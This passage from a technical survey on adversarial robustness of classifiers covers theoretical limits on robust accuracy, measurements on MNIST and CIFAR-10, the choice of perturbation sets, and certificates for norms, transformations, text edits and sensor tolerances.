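2. The flat boundary halfway between the centres achieves this rate. An attacker can cause an error only if an input lies within ε of that boundary or already on the wrong side, and the probability of this is also Φ(−(3 − ε)/σ).

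The certificate for a flat boundary is exact, so certified accuracy can reach the limit too. At radius 2, a certified accuracy of 84.1% is the best possible when σ = 1, but it is 13.6 points below what a linear classifier achieves when σ = 0.5. At radius 3, the spread no longer matters because the attacker can place one class exactly on top of the other.

Here the same boundary is best at every radius, so robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy. Bhagoji and colleagues show that this changes when the attacker's norm doesn't match the shape of the data. Suppose an attacker can change each input value by up to 0.2, and σ is 1. One strong input averages +2 in one class and −2 in the other, while 100 weak inputs each average +0.2 and −0.2. The attacker can erase the difference between the class averages for every weak input, but can only shrink the strong input's averages from ±2 to ±1.8.

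| Classifier | Clean error | Error at ℓ∞ radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker (uses all inputs) | 0.23% | 10.2% |
| Best against the attacker (uses only the strong input) | 2.3% | 3.6% |

The weak inputs are the kind of useful but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. In this task, no classifier can achieve both the lowest possible clean error and the lowest possible error under attack, however well it is trained.

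When classes overlap, some error remains even without an attacker. The lowest possible clean error is the Bayes error, which is 0.13% for σ = 1. Zhang and Sun prove in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) that the best robust accuracy can't exceed the best clean accuracy. They also give a stronger limit: for K classes, the robust error is at least K/(K − 1) times the Bayes error. They treat robustness as unattainable at every input whose label is uncertain. The best guess at such an input is wrong with probability at most (K − 1)/K, so these inputs must be at least K/(K − 1) times as common as unavoidable errors.

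That is stricter than the usual count, which treats a correct and stable guess at an uncertain input as a success. With σ = 1 and a radius of 0.01, the best error under attack is 0.14%, well below 0.27%, which is twice the Bayes error. For robust accuracy as usually defined, only the weaker limit holds, which is that certification cannot remove the errors that come from ambiguous labels.

### Concentration of measure

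The Gaussian example has two classes of a known shape. Several theorems from 2018 and 2019 are more general, and most of them rely on concentration of measure, which means that high-dimensional probability distributions tend to have almost all of their points close to any set that isn't extremely unlikely.

Coin tosses illustrate the effect. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, about 1% of sequences contain more than 5,116 heads. Changing 117 tails to heads turns a typical sequence with 5,000 heads into one of these rare sequences. About 99% of all sequences can be made into one by changing at most about 230 tosses, or 2.3% of the total. This percentage shrinks as the number of tosses grows.

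Suppose a classifier's inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution and it misclassifies 1% of them. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that if a set has probability Φ(a), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the points within distance r of it have probability at least Φ(a + r). For the set of misclassified inputs, a is −2.33, so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error and at least 99% lie within 4.65. These distances don't depend on the number of dimensions, but the typical length of an input grows with the square root of that number. In 3,072 dimensions the typical length is 55, so a change of about 8% of that length is enough to reach an error from at least 99% of inputs.

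This is true however the errors are arranged, because among sets of the same probability, one bounded by a flat surface has the fewest inputs within any given distance of it.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) traces this line of work to *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The earlier paper assumed that inputs are spread evenly over high-dimensional spheres and proved a relation, for any classifier, between the error rate and the average distance from an input to the nearest error. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, if a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong, at least half of all inputs lie within about 0.042 of an error. Later work extended the result to any distribution with enough concentration.

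Dohmatob's *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gave a limit in which the attacker's radius depends on the variance within a class. Bhagoji and colleagues explain that such limits start from a classifier's ordinary error rate and apply only above a critical radius. If a classifier gets 1% of a Gaussian class with standard deviation σ wrong, an attacker who can move each input by up to 2.33σ can cause errors on at least half the class.

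A smaller spread makes this radius smaller, whereas a smaller σ lowered the error under attack in the earlier table, because the two calculations hold different things fixed. If the error rate stays at 1%, a tighter class must lie closer to its errors. If the centres stay 3 units from the boundary, a tighter class has far fewer errors before any attack, and the radius at which half the class fails stays at 3. To work out the limit, a designer needs to know the within-class spread and either the error rate or the distance to the other class.

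Shafahi and colleagues made weaker assumptions about the classes in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2019). Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, state their result for two classes on a sphere. The share of the less common class that has an adversarial example within distance ε, measured along the surface, is at least

1 − αβ exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

where n is the number of dimensions, α is the highest density that this class reaches anywhere and β depends only on n. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponential is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. If the class is spread fairly evenly over the sphere, almost all of it is vulnerable.

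However, the bound becomes useless if the class is several million times denser than an even spread. In 3,072 dimensions, a class is already dense enough if it evenly fills a round cap that reaches 84° from its centre, only 6° short of a hemisphere.

Two of the researchers behind the 2015 bound took a different approach. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a generator turns d independent Gaussian numbers into an image. A step of length 1 in those numbers changes the image by at most L. If no class contains more than half the images, the share of images that change label within a distance η is at least

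1 − √(π/2) × exp(−η²/(2L²)).

For η = 2L, this is 83%. The images are scaled so that their typical length is about √d, so 2L is a small change if d is large and the generator is smooth. The share of vulnerable images is higher with more classes.

This theorem holds even for a classifier that makes no errors, because it applies to every way of dividing the images into classes, including the way people do. If the theorem implied that tiny changes flip most labels, it would imply the same of the true labels. As Fawzi and colleagues point out, either small changes can fool people too, or natural images don't come from a smooth, high-dimensional generator. In the first case, the theorem shows that the bound on variation in the data is small, and a classifier that changes its label after a small change to the image may be right to do so.

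They also calculated the limit for real data by training a generator with 100 inputs on each dataset. Each figure is a percentage of the typical length of an image, and a change of that size is enough to alter the classification of a quarter of the images.

| Data and network | Limit for any classifier | Measured, changes that stay among generated images | Measured, any change |
|---|---|---|---|
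| House numbers, ResNet-101 | 36% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 10% | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, the same design with adversarial training | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The adversarially trained network falls short of the limit by a factor of 50. Part of this gap may exist because the limit is loose, since the researchers suspect that their estimate of the generator's smoothness is conservative. Changes that move an image outside the set of generated images can't account for the whole gap. A classifier can first replace an image with the nearest one the generator can produce and then label that. This provably retains at least half of the robustness measured among generated images, which for the adversarially trained network would be about 0.4%.

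### How data can escape

Pal and colleagues asked what the data must look like if a robust classifier does exist. They scaled inputs to lie in a ball of radius 1 and considered a classifier whose error is at most δ under ℓ2 changes of length ε. At least one class must then have a share 1 − δ of its inputs in a region whose volume is at most

C × exp(−nε),

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

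An input is robust to perturbations of size ε only if it lies at least ε inside its class's region. Peeling a layer of thickness ε off a high-dimensional region removes nearly all its volume. For a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, peeling off 0.01 leaves 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, of the volume.

Pal and colleagues call data concentrated when they occupy a tiny part of the input space. This differs from concentration of measure, which means that most of the data lie close to any set of moderate probability. The impossibility theorems require the data to be spread out, so they may not apply to data in a tiny region.

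Two classes might occupy the same small volume, so occupying one does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Pal and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem with a stronger condition. A robust classifier exists if each class lies mostly in its own region and few of its inputs come within 2ε of another class's region.

They construct an example on the same sphere that Shafahi and colleagues studied. One class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point, with every distance up to 0.1 equally likely. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary that cuts off the small cap separates them. At ε = 0.01, an attacker can change the classification of only the 10% of the first class nearest the edge and almost none of the second, since nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere is far from any small cap. The error under attack is about 5%.

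These results refute the claim that every classifier for high-dimensional data must be fragile, but they don't prove that photographs have the necessary structure. Pal and colleagues infer that photographs probably do, because people recognise objects reliably despite small changes and certified networks already have some success on standard datasets.

### Measured concentration on MNIST and CIFAR-10

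Mahloujifar and colleagues tested directly whether concentration explains the failures of real networks. They looked for the region where a classifier's unavoidable errors would put the fewest images within an attacker's reach. For ℓ∞ changes, they covered the densest clusters of training images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They then measured what fraction of test images lay in this region and what fraction lay within ε of it.

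| Data | ℓ∞ radius | Images in the error region | Images within the radius of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.23% | 3.64% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% | 7.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.72% | 8.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% | 28.83% |

If concentration were strong, small perturbations could make a classifier with a 6% error rate on CIFAR-10 misclassify almost every image. With perturbations of up to 8/255, that share need only be 18%. The true minimum may be lower, because the search covered only one family of regions and wasn't guaranteed to find the best one.

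For a fair comparison with the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, they repeated the search with error regions about as large as those networks' clean errors. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the best region gave an error under attack of 8.28%, close to the network's 10.70%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best region gave 29.21% and the network had 52.96%, a gap of almost 24 points that concentration can't explain. Later progress supports this conclusion, since the top-ranked network on RobustBench, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has an error under attack of about 26%. This is below the estimate of 29.21%, which is possible because the estimate isn't a strict limit.

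For ℓ2 changes, the results left even more room for robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, only 5.83% of the images were within 0.49 of an error region that itself contained 5.14% of them. On MNIST at a radius of 1.5, the corresponding estimate was 2.12%, compared with 20% for the most robust network found in the literature.

The search shows only where errors could be, and Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that training a classifier to make its errors there might be infeasible. The search also does not account for the distance between classes, because they count an error when the classifier disagrees with the true label of the altered image. A perturbation that turns a 3 into a real 5 therefore causes no error if the classifier also changes its answer to 5. The usual definition requires the classifier to give the original label throughout the ball, so classes that lie close together further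 limit robustness.

### Pairs that no classifier can separate

Bhagoji and colleagues measured that second limit. If two images from different classes lie within 2ε of each other, an attacker can change both into the same image halfway between them. A classifier gives that image only one label, so it must misclassify at least one of the pair.

The lowest possible error on a set of images depends on how many pairs can be formed, without reusing an image, from images of different classes that lie within 2ε of each other. If each class has four images and at most two such pairs can be formed, any classifier must get at least two of the eight images wrong under attack, an error of 25%. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier achieves this minimum. Their result uses optimal transport, the study of how to move one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here the cost of moving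 an image is 0 if it lies within 2ε of its partner and 1 otherwise. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) later used optimal transport to derive explicit limits from the geometry of each class.

They took 2,000 training images from each of the classes numbered 3 and 7 in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and compared the limit with adversarially trained networks under ℓ2 attack. The networks did worse than the limit, and the gap grew with the radius, most of all on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training stopped working beyond a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet the CIFAR-10 classes lay furthest apart, and reducing the best possible classifier to guessing took a much larger radius there than on the other two datasets.

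For ℓ∞ changes, the classes were so far apart that the limits were of little interest. Yang and colleagues report that other studies using this approach found a minimum error of zero at the usual radii.

### The distance between classes

Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured class separation on images of house numbers and on Restricted ImageNet. The table compares half the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes with the radius that researchers usually test. The figure for house numbers leaves out three duplicate or very noisy images, and Restricted ImageNet also contains a few such images.

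| Data | Usual radius | Half the smallest distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.369 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.106 | 3.4 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.047 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.090 | 18 |

Half the distance between images of different classes matters because an attacker can move both images. Yang and colleagues prove that if all inputs of different classes lie at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and robust up to radius r. If an attacker changes an input by ε, where ε is less than r, the correct class is at most ε away and every other class is at least 2r − ε away, so the label stays the same. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, these bounds are 0.031 and 0.181.

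They conclude that robustness and accuracy don't conflict in principle on these datasets, and blame current training methods for the conflict seen in practice. In their experiments, robust networks did much better on training images than on test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed that gap for two methods.

A robust classifier can be hard to learn even when one exists. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, studied linear classifiers for data that a flat boundary can separate while staying at least the attack radius r from every example. A perfect robust classifier therefore exists, unlike in the work of Schmidt and colleagues, where the classes overlap. They proved that for some such data, every training method has an expected error under attack of at least a constant times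 d/n, where d is the number of inputs and n the number of training examples. Without an attack, a classifier trained on the same data can have an error proportional to 1/n.

Extra separation removes the dependence on d. If a flat boundary leaves room for r + γ, their algorithm achieves an expected error under attack proportional to

Δ²/(γ²n),

where Δ is the greatest distance between any two inputs. Doubling the spare room γ cuts the number of examples needed for a given error to a quarter. Classes that are only just far enough apart for a certificate may therefore need far more data than classes with room to spare.

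### What a finite sample can hide

The pairing method and the nearest-image distances both describe the images in a dataset, and they can be badly misleading for new inputs. For example, if the two bell-shaped classes have σ = 1 in 3,072 dimensions and their centres are still 3 units from the boundary, no classifier can achieve more than 50% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 3.

A sample would not reveal this. Random variation in 3,072 directions puts two inputs from the same class about 78.4 apart and two from different classes about 78.6 apart. Among 5,000 inputs from each class, the closest pair with different labels would almost certainly be more than 70 apart. Perfect robustness would therefore seem possible up to a radius of 35 under the nearest-image measurement. The pairing method would give a minimum error of zero at radius 3, because no two inputs with different labels would be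 within 6 of each other. A separate test set of the same size would lead to the same conclusions.

Yang and colleagues recognise that they measured samples and not distributions, but argue that images close to another class must be rare if none appear in the test set, so high robustness on these test sets should still be possible. This is correct for the test set itself. But the bell-shaped classes satisfy the same condition, and a classifier that is robust on every sampled input would still fail on half of the new ones. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) raises the related problem that, even in a dataset with well-separated classes, an image can lie closer to images of another class than to any of its own, so a classifier that relies on the nearest image may be robust and wrong.

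Photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution. If they vary in far fewer than 3,072 directions, as the results of Pal and colleagues would suggest, a sample of 50,000 covers them much better. The smallest distances are then better evidence about unseen images, but nobody has shown how much better.

Mahloujifar and colleagues found the error region on training images and checked it on test images, so their measurements are less vulnerable to this problem. On CIFAR-10, 13.69% of training images and 18.13% of test images were within 8/255 of the region. Their result that concentration can't account for the observed failures is therefore more secure than the claim that perfect robustness is possible.

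The highest achievable robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is still unknown. The measured distances allow for 100%, and the best networks are about 74% accurate under attack. Better methods could close some of that gap, but present measurements are not enough to determine how much of it comes from the photographs themselves.

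## 2018 to 2026: which changes should a certificate cover?

Both the limits on robust accuracy and the certificates depend on the perturbation set. For images, researchers have mostly chosen a small ball in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, often assuming that an attacker wants a change nobody will notice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) checked that assumption by looking for a real product or service whose attackers could make only undetectable changes, and they found no compelling example.

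### What attackers are free to change

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they can submit to the classifier:

| What the attacker can submit | Who picks the starting input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An indistinguishable change | Chance | None that they found convincing |
| A change that preserves the content | Chance | A pirate alters a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
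| Anything that looks unsuspicious | The attacker | A banned visitor in disguise walks past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Anything with the required content | The attacker | Spam must carry its advertisement, and malware must still work |
| Anything at all | The attacker | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The pirate's viewers will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border, so the pirate has no reason to keep the changes small. The attackers in the last three rows, like the spammers in the 2011 paper, don't need a particular starting input, so there is no obvious neighbourhood for a certificate to cover.

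Many papers justify studying small perturbations with the example of a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that a vandal could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no expertise and works on every car. Designers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because wind blows signs down.

An attacker can also submit ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. This takes fewer tries against a defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies 12.7% of unaltered photographs, so an attacker needs about 8 tries on average. With ordinary training, the same network misclassifies 4.8%, and the attacker needs about 21.

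Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with the others about how to weigh such errors. He argued that designers should estimate how often attackers will be present and how easily they can find and repeat an error. The paper reproduces a comparison in which one defended network beat an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

### The norm ball as a minimum

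Mangal and colleagues defend the norm ball as a minimal requirement for classifiers in security-critical uses. The argument runs as follows:

1. A small enough change to the pixels leaves a picture looking the same, so the right label stays the same.
2. Realistic attackers can make such changes, as well as many larger ones.
3. A classifier that fails against the small changes therefore fails against realistic attackers too.

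A norm ball also has an exact definition, which a proof needs. Gilmer and colleagues describe the ball as a way to give every point near a labelled image the same label, so researchers can test a classifier on new inputs without asking people to label each one. They add that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant it as a toy problem in 2014 and hoped its solutions would also work on harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions were networks trained directly on the toy problem, and they didn't seem to work on harder ones.

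Gilmer and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had then broken within its ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Their attack changed the background freely but left alone every pixel on or near the digit's strokes. The digits stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A simpler attack drew a line at a random angle across the image and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

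A larger radius wouldn't solve this, because the background changes were so big that a ball containing them would also contain images of other digits. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel causes the same difficulty. In a picture of black and white stripes one pixel wide, the shift changes every value by the full range, yet a person would hardly notice.

Whether the minimum requirement makes sense depends on the kind of input. It does for pixels, where a small numerical change is harmless and easy to make. But in a program for an ordinary PC processor, the smallest possible numerical change to a byte, such as from 116 to 117, can turn "jump if equal" into "jump if not equal" and may break the program.

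### When the right answer changes inside the ball

The first step of the argument holds only if the radius stays within the data variation bound, beyond which the true label can change.

Tramèr and colleagues, whose altered 3 appeared in the first section, looked for MNIST digits whose true label changes inside the ball. For ℓ∞ changes, they proceeded as follows:

1. Take a test digit and choose a class it could plausibly turn into, such as 7 or 4 for a 1.
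2. Rotate the training images of that class by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to six pixels, and stretch or resize them. Keep the version closest to the test digit.
3. Move each pixel of the test digit towards that version, by at most ε.

They made 100 images this way at each radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people chose the same new digit.

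| ℓ∞ radius | True label changed, automated method | True label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Carelessness doesn't explain these results, since everyone agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits. The jump between radii 0.3 and 0.4 plausibly comes from the relative brightness of old and new strokes. At 0.3, an attacker can fade an old white stroke to a brightness of 0.7 and draw a new one at 0.3, so the old stroke still dominates. At 0.4, the strokes have brightnesses of 0.6 and 0.4 and stand out almost equally. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust on images of two different classes.

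Tramèr and colleagues then tested the images on a network that Zhang and colleagues had certified in 2019. The proof guaranteed that the network would give the original label to at least 87% of MNIST test digits under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 handmade images, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, little better than the 10% expected from random guessing.

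The proof was correct, but the radius was too large for the task. If a skilled person can change the true label of 88% of digits within a radius of 0.4, a classifier that is right throughout the ball can keep its label constant for only about 12% of all digits. At a certified accuracy of 87%, most of the certified digits are then ones that the classifier must get wrong somewhere in the ball.

More robust networks did worse on these images. The table covers only the automatically generated images that people had relabeled, and shows how often each network gave the new label.

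| Network | ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | ℓ∞ radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at radius 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, which rounds pixels to black or white | 0% | 8% |

These percentages rest on a few dozen images, so small differences mean little, but the undefended network has a clear lead at both radii.

The results also show that a change of 0.3 is unsafe for at least a fifth of the MNIST digits, even though the distances between training images suggest it is safe. Those distances can therefore be a misleading guide to choosing a radius.

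Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of pixels brighter than one half predicts fairly well whether an MNIST digit is an 8. An ℓ∞ change of 0.4 hardly affects this count, because nearly all the pixels are close to black or white. A network can therefore use the count to be accurate and provably stable, even though it isn't what makes a digit an 8. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained for large radii still agreed with them less often than the undefended network did.

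A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Anyone could then classify every image correctly by storing one labelled example per class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example.

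### The 90% plateau for photographs

Researchers usually test CIFAR-10 classifiers at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people, so the usual radius is about a third of one known to be too large. Once robust accuracy passed 70%, it began to matter in practice whether 8/255 is itself small enough.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robust accuracy grows with network size, the amount of training data and the quality of artificially generated images. According to Brau and colleagues, their best network learned from 300 million generated images, took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train and reached 74% robust accuracy. The fitted curve levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times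 as many as the best network took.

Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90% too, and attributed this to attacks producing images that no longer fit their original labels. Neither figure is precise, because the human test was small and the curve extends far beyond any trained network. But the explanation agrees with what happened on MNIST.

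If it is right, changes of at most 8/255 can alter the true label of about a tenth of CIFAR-10 photographs, even though the photographs are far enough apart to allow perfect robustness. A certified accuracy of 97% at this radius would then be a reason to suspect the benchmark, but the gap between 74% and 90% would still be a real weakness of the network.

### Converting a radius from one norm to another

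A certificate in one norm also covers some changes measured in another. Suppose an ℓ2 certificate has radius r, and an attacker can change each of an image's d values by up to ε. The squares of the changes sum to at most dε², so the ℓ2 length of the total change is at most ε√d, which the attacker reaches by changing every value by exactly ε. The certificate therefore covers the attack if ε is at most r/√d.

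For a CIFAR-10 image, √3072 is 55.4. An ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.5/55.4 = 0.009, or 2.3/255.

The general rule comes from comparing averages. For p smaller than q, the power-mean inequality states that

(average of |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ (average of |δᵢ|^q)^(1/q).

Replacing each average with a sum divided by d gives

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q) × ‖δ‖_q.

If q is larger than p, an ℓp certificate of radius r covers every ℓq change of size up to r × d^(1/q − 1/p), where d is the input dimension and 1/q counts as zero for ℓ∞. If q is smaller than p, the certificate covers ℓq changes of size up to r, because the ℓp norm of a change never exceeds its ℓq norm. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) derive the same factors and warn that a mismatch between the certified norm and the attacker's can create a false sense of security.

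| Certificate for a CIFAR-10 image | ℓ2 change it covers | ℓ∞ change it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 radius 36/255 | 0.14 | 0.65/255 |
| ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| ℓ2 radius 1.74 | 1.74 | 8/255 |
| ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 0.031 | 8/255 |

Converting a certificate between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 loses a lot in both directions. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 covers an ℓ2 change of only 0.031, because an attacker in ℓ2 could put the whole change into a single value. No conversion that uses only the radius can do better. A particular classifier may still withstand larger changes, but this would require a separate proof.

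The first row relates the ℓ2 radius of 36/255 in the certificates of Lai and colleagues to a camera's rounding error. A camera that rounds every value to the nearest of 256 levels changes each value by at most half a level, or 0.5/255. The certificate covers that error on all 3,072 values at once, but not an attack that moves every value by one full level.

### Rotation, brightness and shape

Some harmless changes are large in every norm but simple to describe. Weber (2023), in *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems*, notes that a few parameters, such as an angle, determine changes like rotation, even though the pixels may change a great deal. A certificate can state a range for those parameters instead of a radius for the pixels.

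In the three-pixel classifier from the first section, brightening every pixel by b changes the margin from 0.3 to 0.3 + 3b, so the label changes only when every pixel is darkened by at least 0.1. The safe ℓ∞ radius is smaller, 0.06, because an ℓ∞ attacker can change each pixel independently, darkening two while brightening the third. A certificate that covers only uniform lighting changes can be larger because it excludes such combinations.

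Weber's method for deep networks, TSS, adapts randomized smoothing. It varies the transformation's parameter at random instead of adding noise to each pixel, then takes a vote among the network's predictions. Two successive brightness shifts have the same effect as a single shift equal to their sum, so the formula from Cohen and colleagues applies to the brightness parameter. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 0.1 and at least 99% of the votes go to the top class, the label stays the same for any shift smaller than 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.233, as long as the software doesn't clip pixel values at black or white. On a CIFAR-10 image, a shift of that size has an ℓ2 length of almost 13.

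Certifying rotation takes an extra step because most pixels in a rotated picture fall between the points of the grid, and the software has to estimate their values from their neighbours. Turning a picture by 5 degrees twice therefore doesn't give exactly the same result as turning it by 10 degrees once. TSS calculates a bound on this error and allows for it in the certificate.

A certificate for brightness covers only one line through a 3,072-dimensional space, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who changes pixels separately. Weber also derives certificates for rotation or scaling combined with a change in brightness and a small ℓ2 perturbation.

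*Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues, 2019) starts from features that an attacker can't change without changing the object. An American stop sign, for example, is an octagon, and few if any other signs have that shape. The system first determines the sign's shape, for instance with a laser scanner, and then chooses only among signs of that shape. Because there were fewer classes to choose from, the certificates covered larger changes to the input. The guarantee also depends on the scanner, so it fails if an attacker can deceive the scanner too.

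### Edits to text and programs

Text has no pixel brightness to adjust, and two texts may differ in length, so changes to text need a different measure. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Changing "pills" to "pi11s" takes two edits.

The number of possible texts grows quickly with the number of edits. For a message of 100 characters and an alphabet of 27, a single edit can produce about 5,300 different texts, which a computer can check one by one. Two edits can produce about 14 million, and each further edit multiplies the number by thousands.

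Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher avoided this search in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025). Brau and colleagues explain that the method bounds how much an edit can change the output of each layer of a text classifier, and so obtains a certificate from a single run of the network. If one edit can lower the margin by at most 0.4 and the margin is 1.5, no three edits can change the label, but four might, since they could lower the margin by 1.6.

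Edit distance, like a norm, can be small between two inputs with different meanings. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" is a one-word edit that reverses the review. A certificate covering all one-word edits would require the classifier to give both reviews the same label, so one would be wrong. Certificates for text classifiers therefore need to restrict the edits they cover, for example by excluding changes to negations or allowing only likely typing errors.

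For malware, the condition is instead that the altered file must still do its damage. Gilmer and colleagues note that malware writers already encrypt their code and vary the routine that decrypts it, so two copies can share few bytes and still do the same thing. A certificate that covers changes up to a fixed number of edits will miss some of these copies, however large that number is. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so a certificate cannot cover every file that behaves like the original.

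A designer can still cover part of the set. The attackers in the 2013 PDF experiment could only add keywords to a file. If a linear detector gives no keyword a negative weight, adding keywords can never lower a file's score. Every malicious file it flags therefore stays flagged however many keywords the attacker adds, so the guarantee needs no radius. However, the detector can no longer treat any keyword as evidence that a file is harmless, which may cause more false alarms. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who can remove or disguise the suspicious keywords.

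### From a sensor's tolerance to a certified set

When errors come from measurement, the designer can often derive the perturbation set from the instrument. Suppose a camera adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 to each value of a CIFAR-sized image. The largest single error is nearly always between 3/255 and 5/255, while the ℓ2 length of the whole error stays close to 55.4/255, or 0.22. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.23 therefore contains almost every error. An ℓ∞ ball would need a radius of about 5/255 and would also contain changes almost five times as long as any in the ℓ2 ball. The ℓ2 norm suits this camera better, though even the ℓ2 ball includes chosen changes that random noise practically never produces.

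Instruments that measure different quantities need different limits. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified, for example, received distances, angles and speeds. In an invented case, a warehouse vehicle measures its distance D from an obstacle and its own speed v, and a classifier chooses between "continue" and "brake". The margin in favour of continuing is

D − 2v − 1.

The vehicle reads a distance of 8 metres and a speed of 3 metres per second, so the margin is 1. The makers of the two sensors state tolerances of 0.5 metres and 0.1 metres per second. The site's safety rule allows the vehicle to continue if D is greater than 2v + 0.5. The designer can then work as follows:

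1. Write down the set. The true distance lies between 7.5 and 8.5, and the true speed between 2.9 and 3.1.
2. Check that the right answer is the same throughout. In the worst case, the distance is 7.5 and the rule requires more than 6.7, so continuing is always right.
3. Find the lowest margin in the set. It is 7.5 − 6.2 − 1 = 0.3, so the classifier always answers "continue" and the certificate is valid.

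A plain ℓ∞ ball would need a radius of 0.5 to include the distance error, and would then also allow speed errors of up to 0.5. The lowest margin in that ball is 7.5 − 7 − 1 = −0.5, so certification fails because of speed errors that the sensor doesn't make.

Dividing each input by its tolerance solves this, because the permitted errors then form an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1, which any ordinary ℓ∞ verifier can handle. In these units, an error of one tolerance in each input lowers the margin by at most 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The safe radius is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so the label holds even if both sensors' errors are about 43% larger than their makers state.

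The set must also include errors that no data sheet lists. If the distance reading is a tenth of a second old, the vehicle may have moved up to 0.31 metres closer. The true distance could then be as low as 7.19 metres, and the lowest margin falls to 7.19 − 6.2 − 1 = −0.01. The certificate no longer holds, because in that corner of the set the classifier would brake even though the safety rule would still allow the vehicle to continue. The designer therefore has to decide whether the certificate must rule out every change of label or only a wrong "continue".

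## 2023 to 2026: how strong certificates have become, and whether they give security

After a designer chooses a perturbation set, as in the warehouse example, the classifier's predictions still need certificates over that set. The number of inputs that can be certified varies widely with the data, the norm and the radius.

### ℓ2 certificates from billion-parameter networks

Networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 give the quickest certificates, since each certificate takes a single run of the network. For years these networks were small, and adding parameters soon stopped helping. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*.

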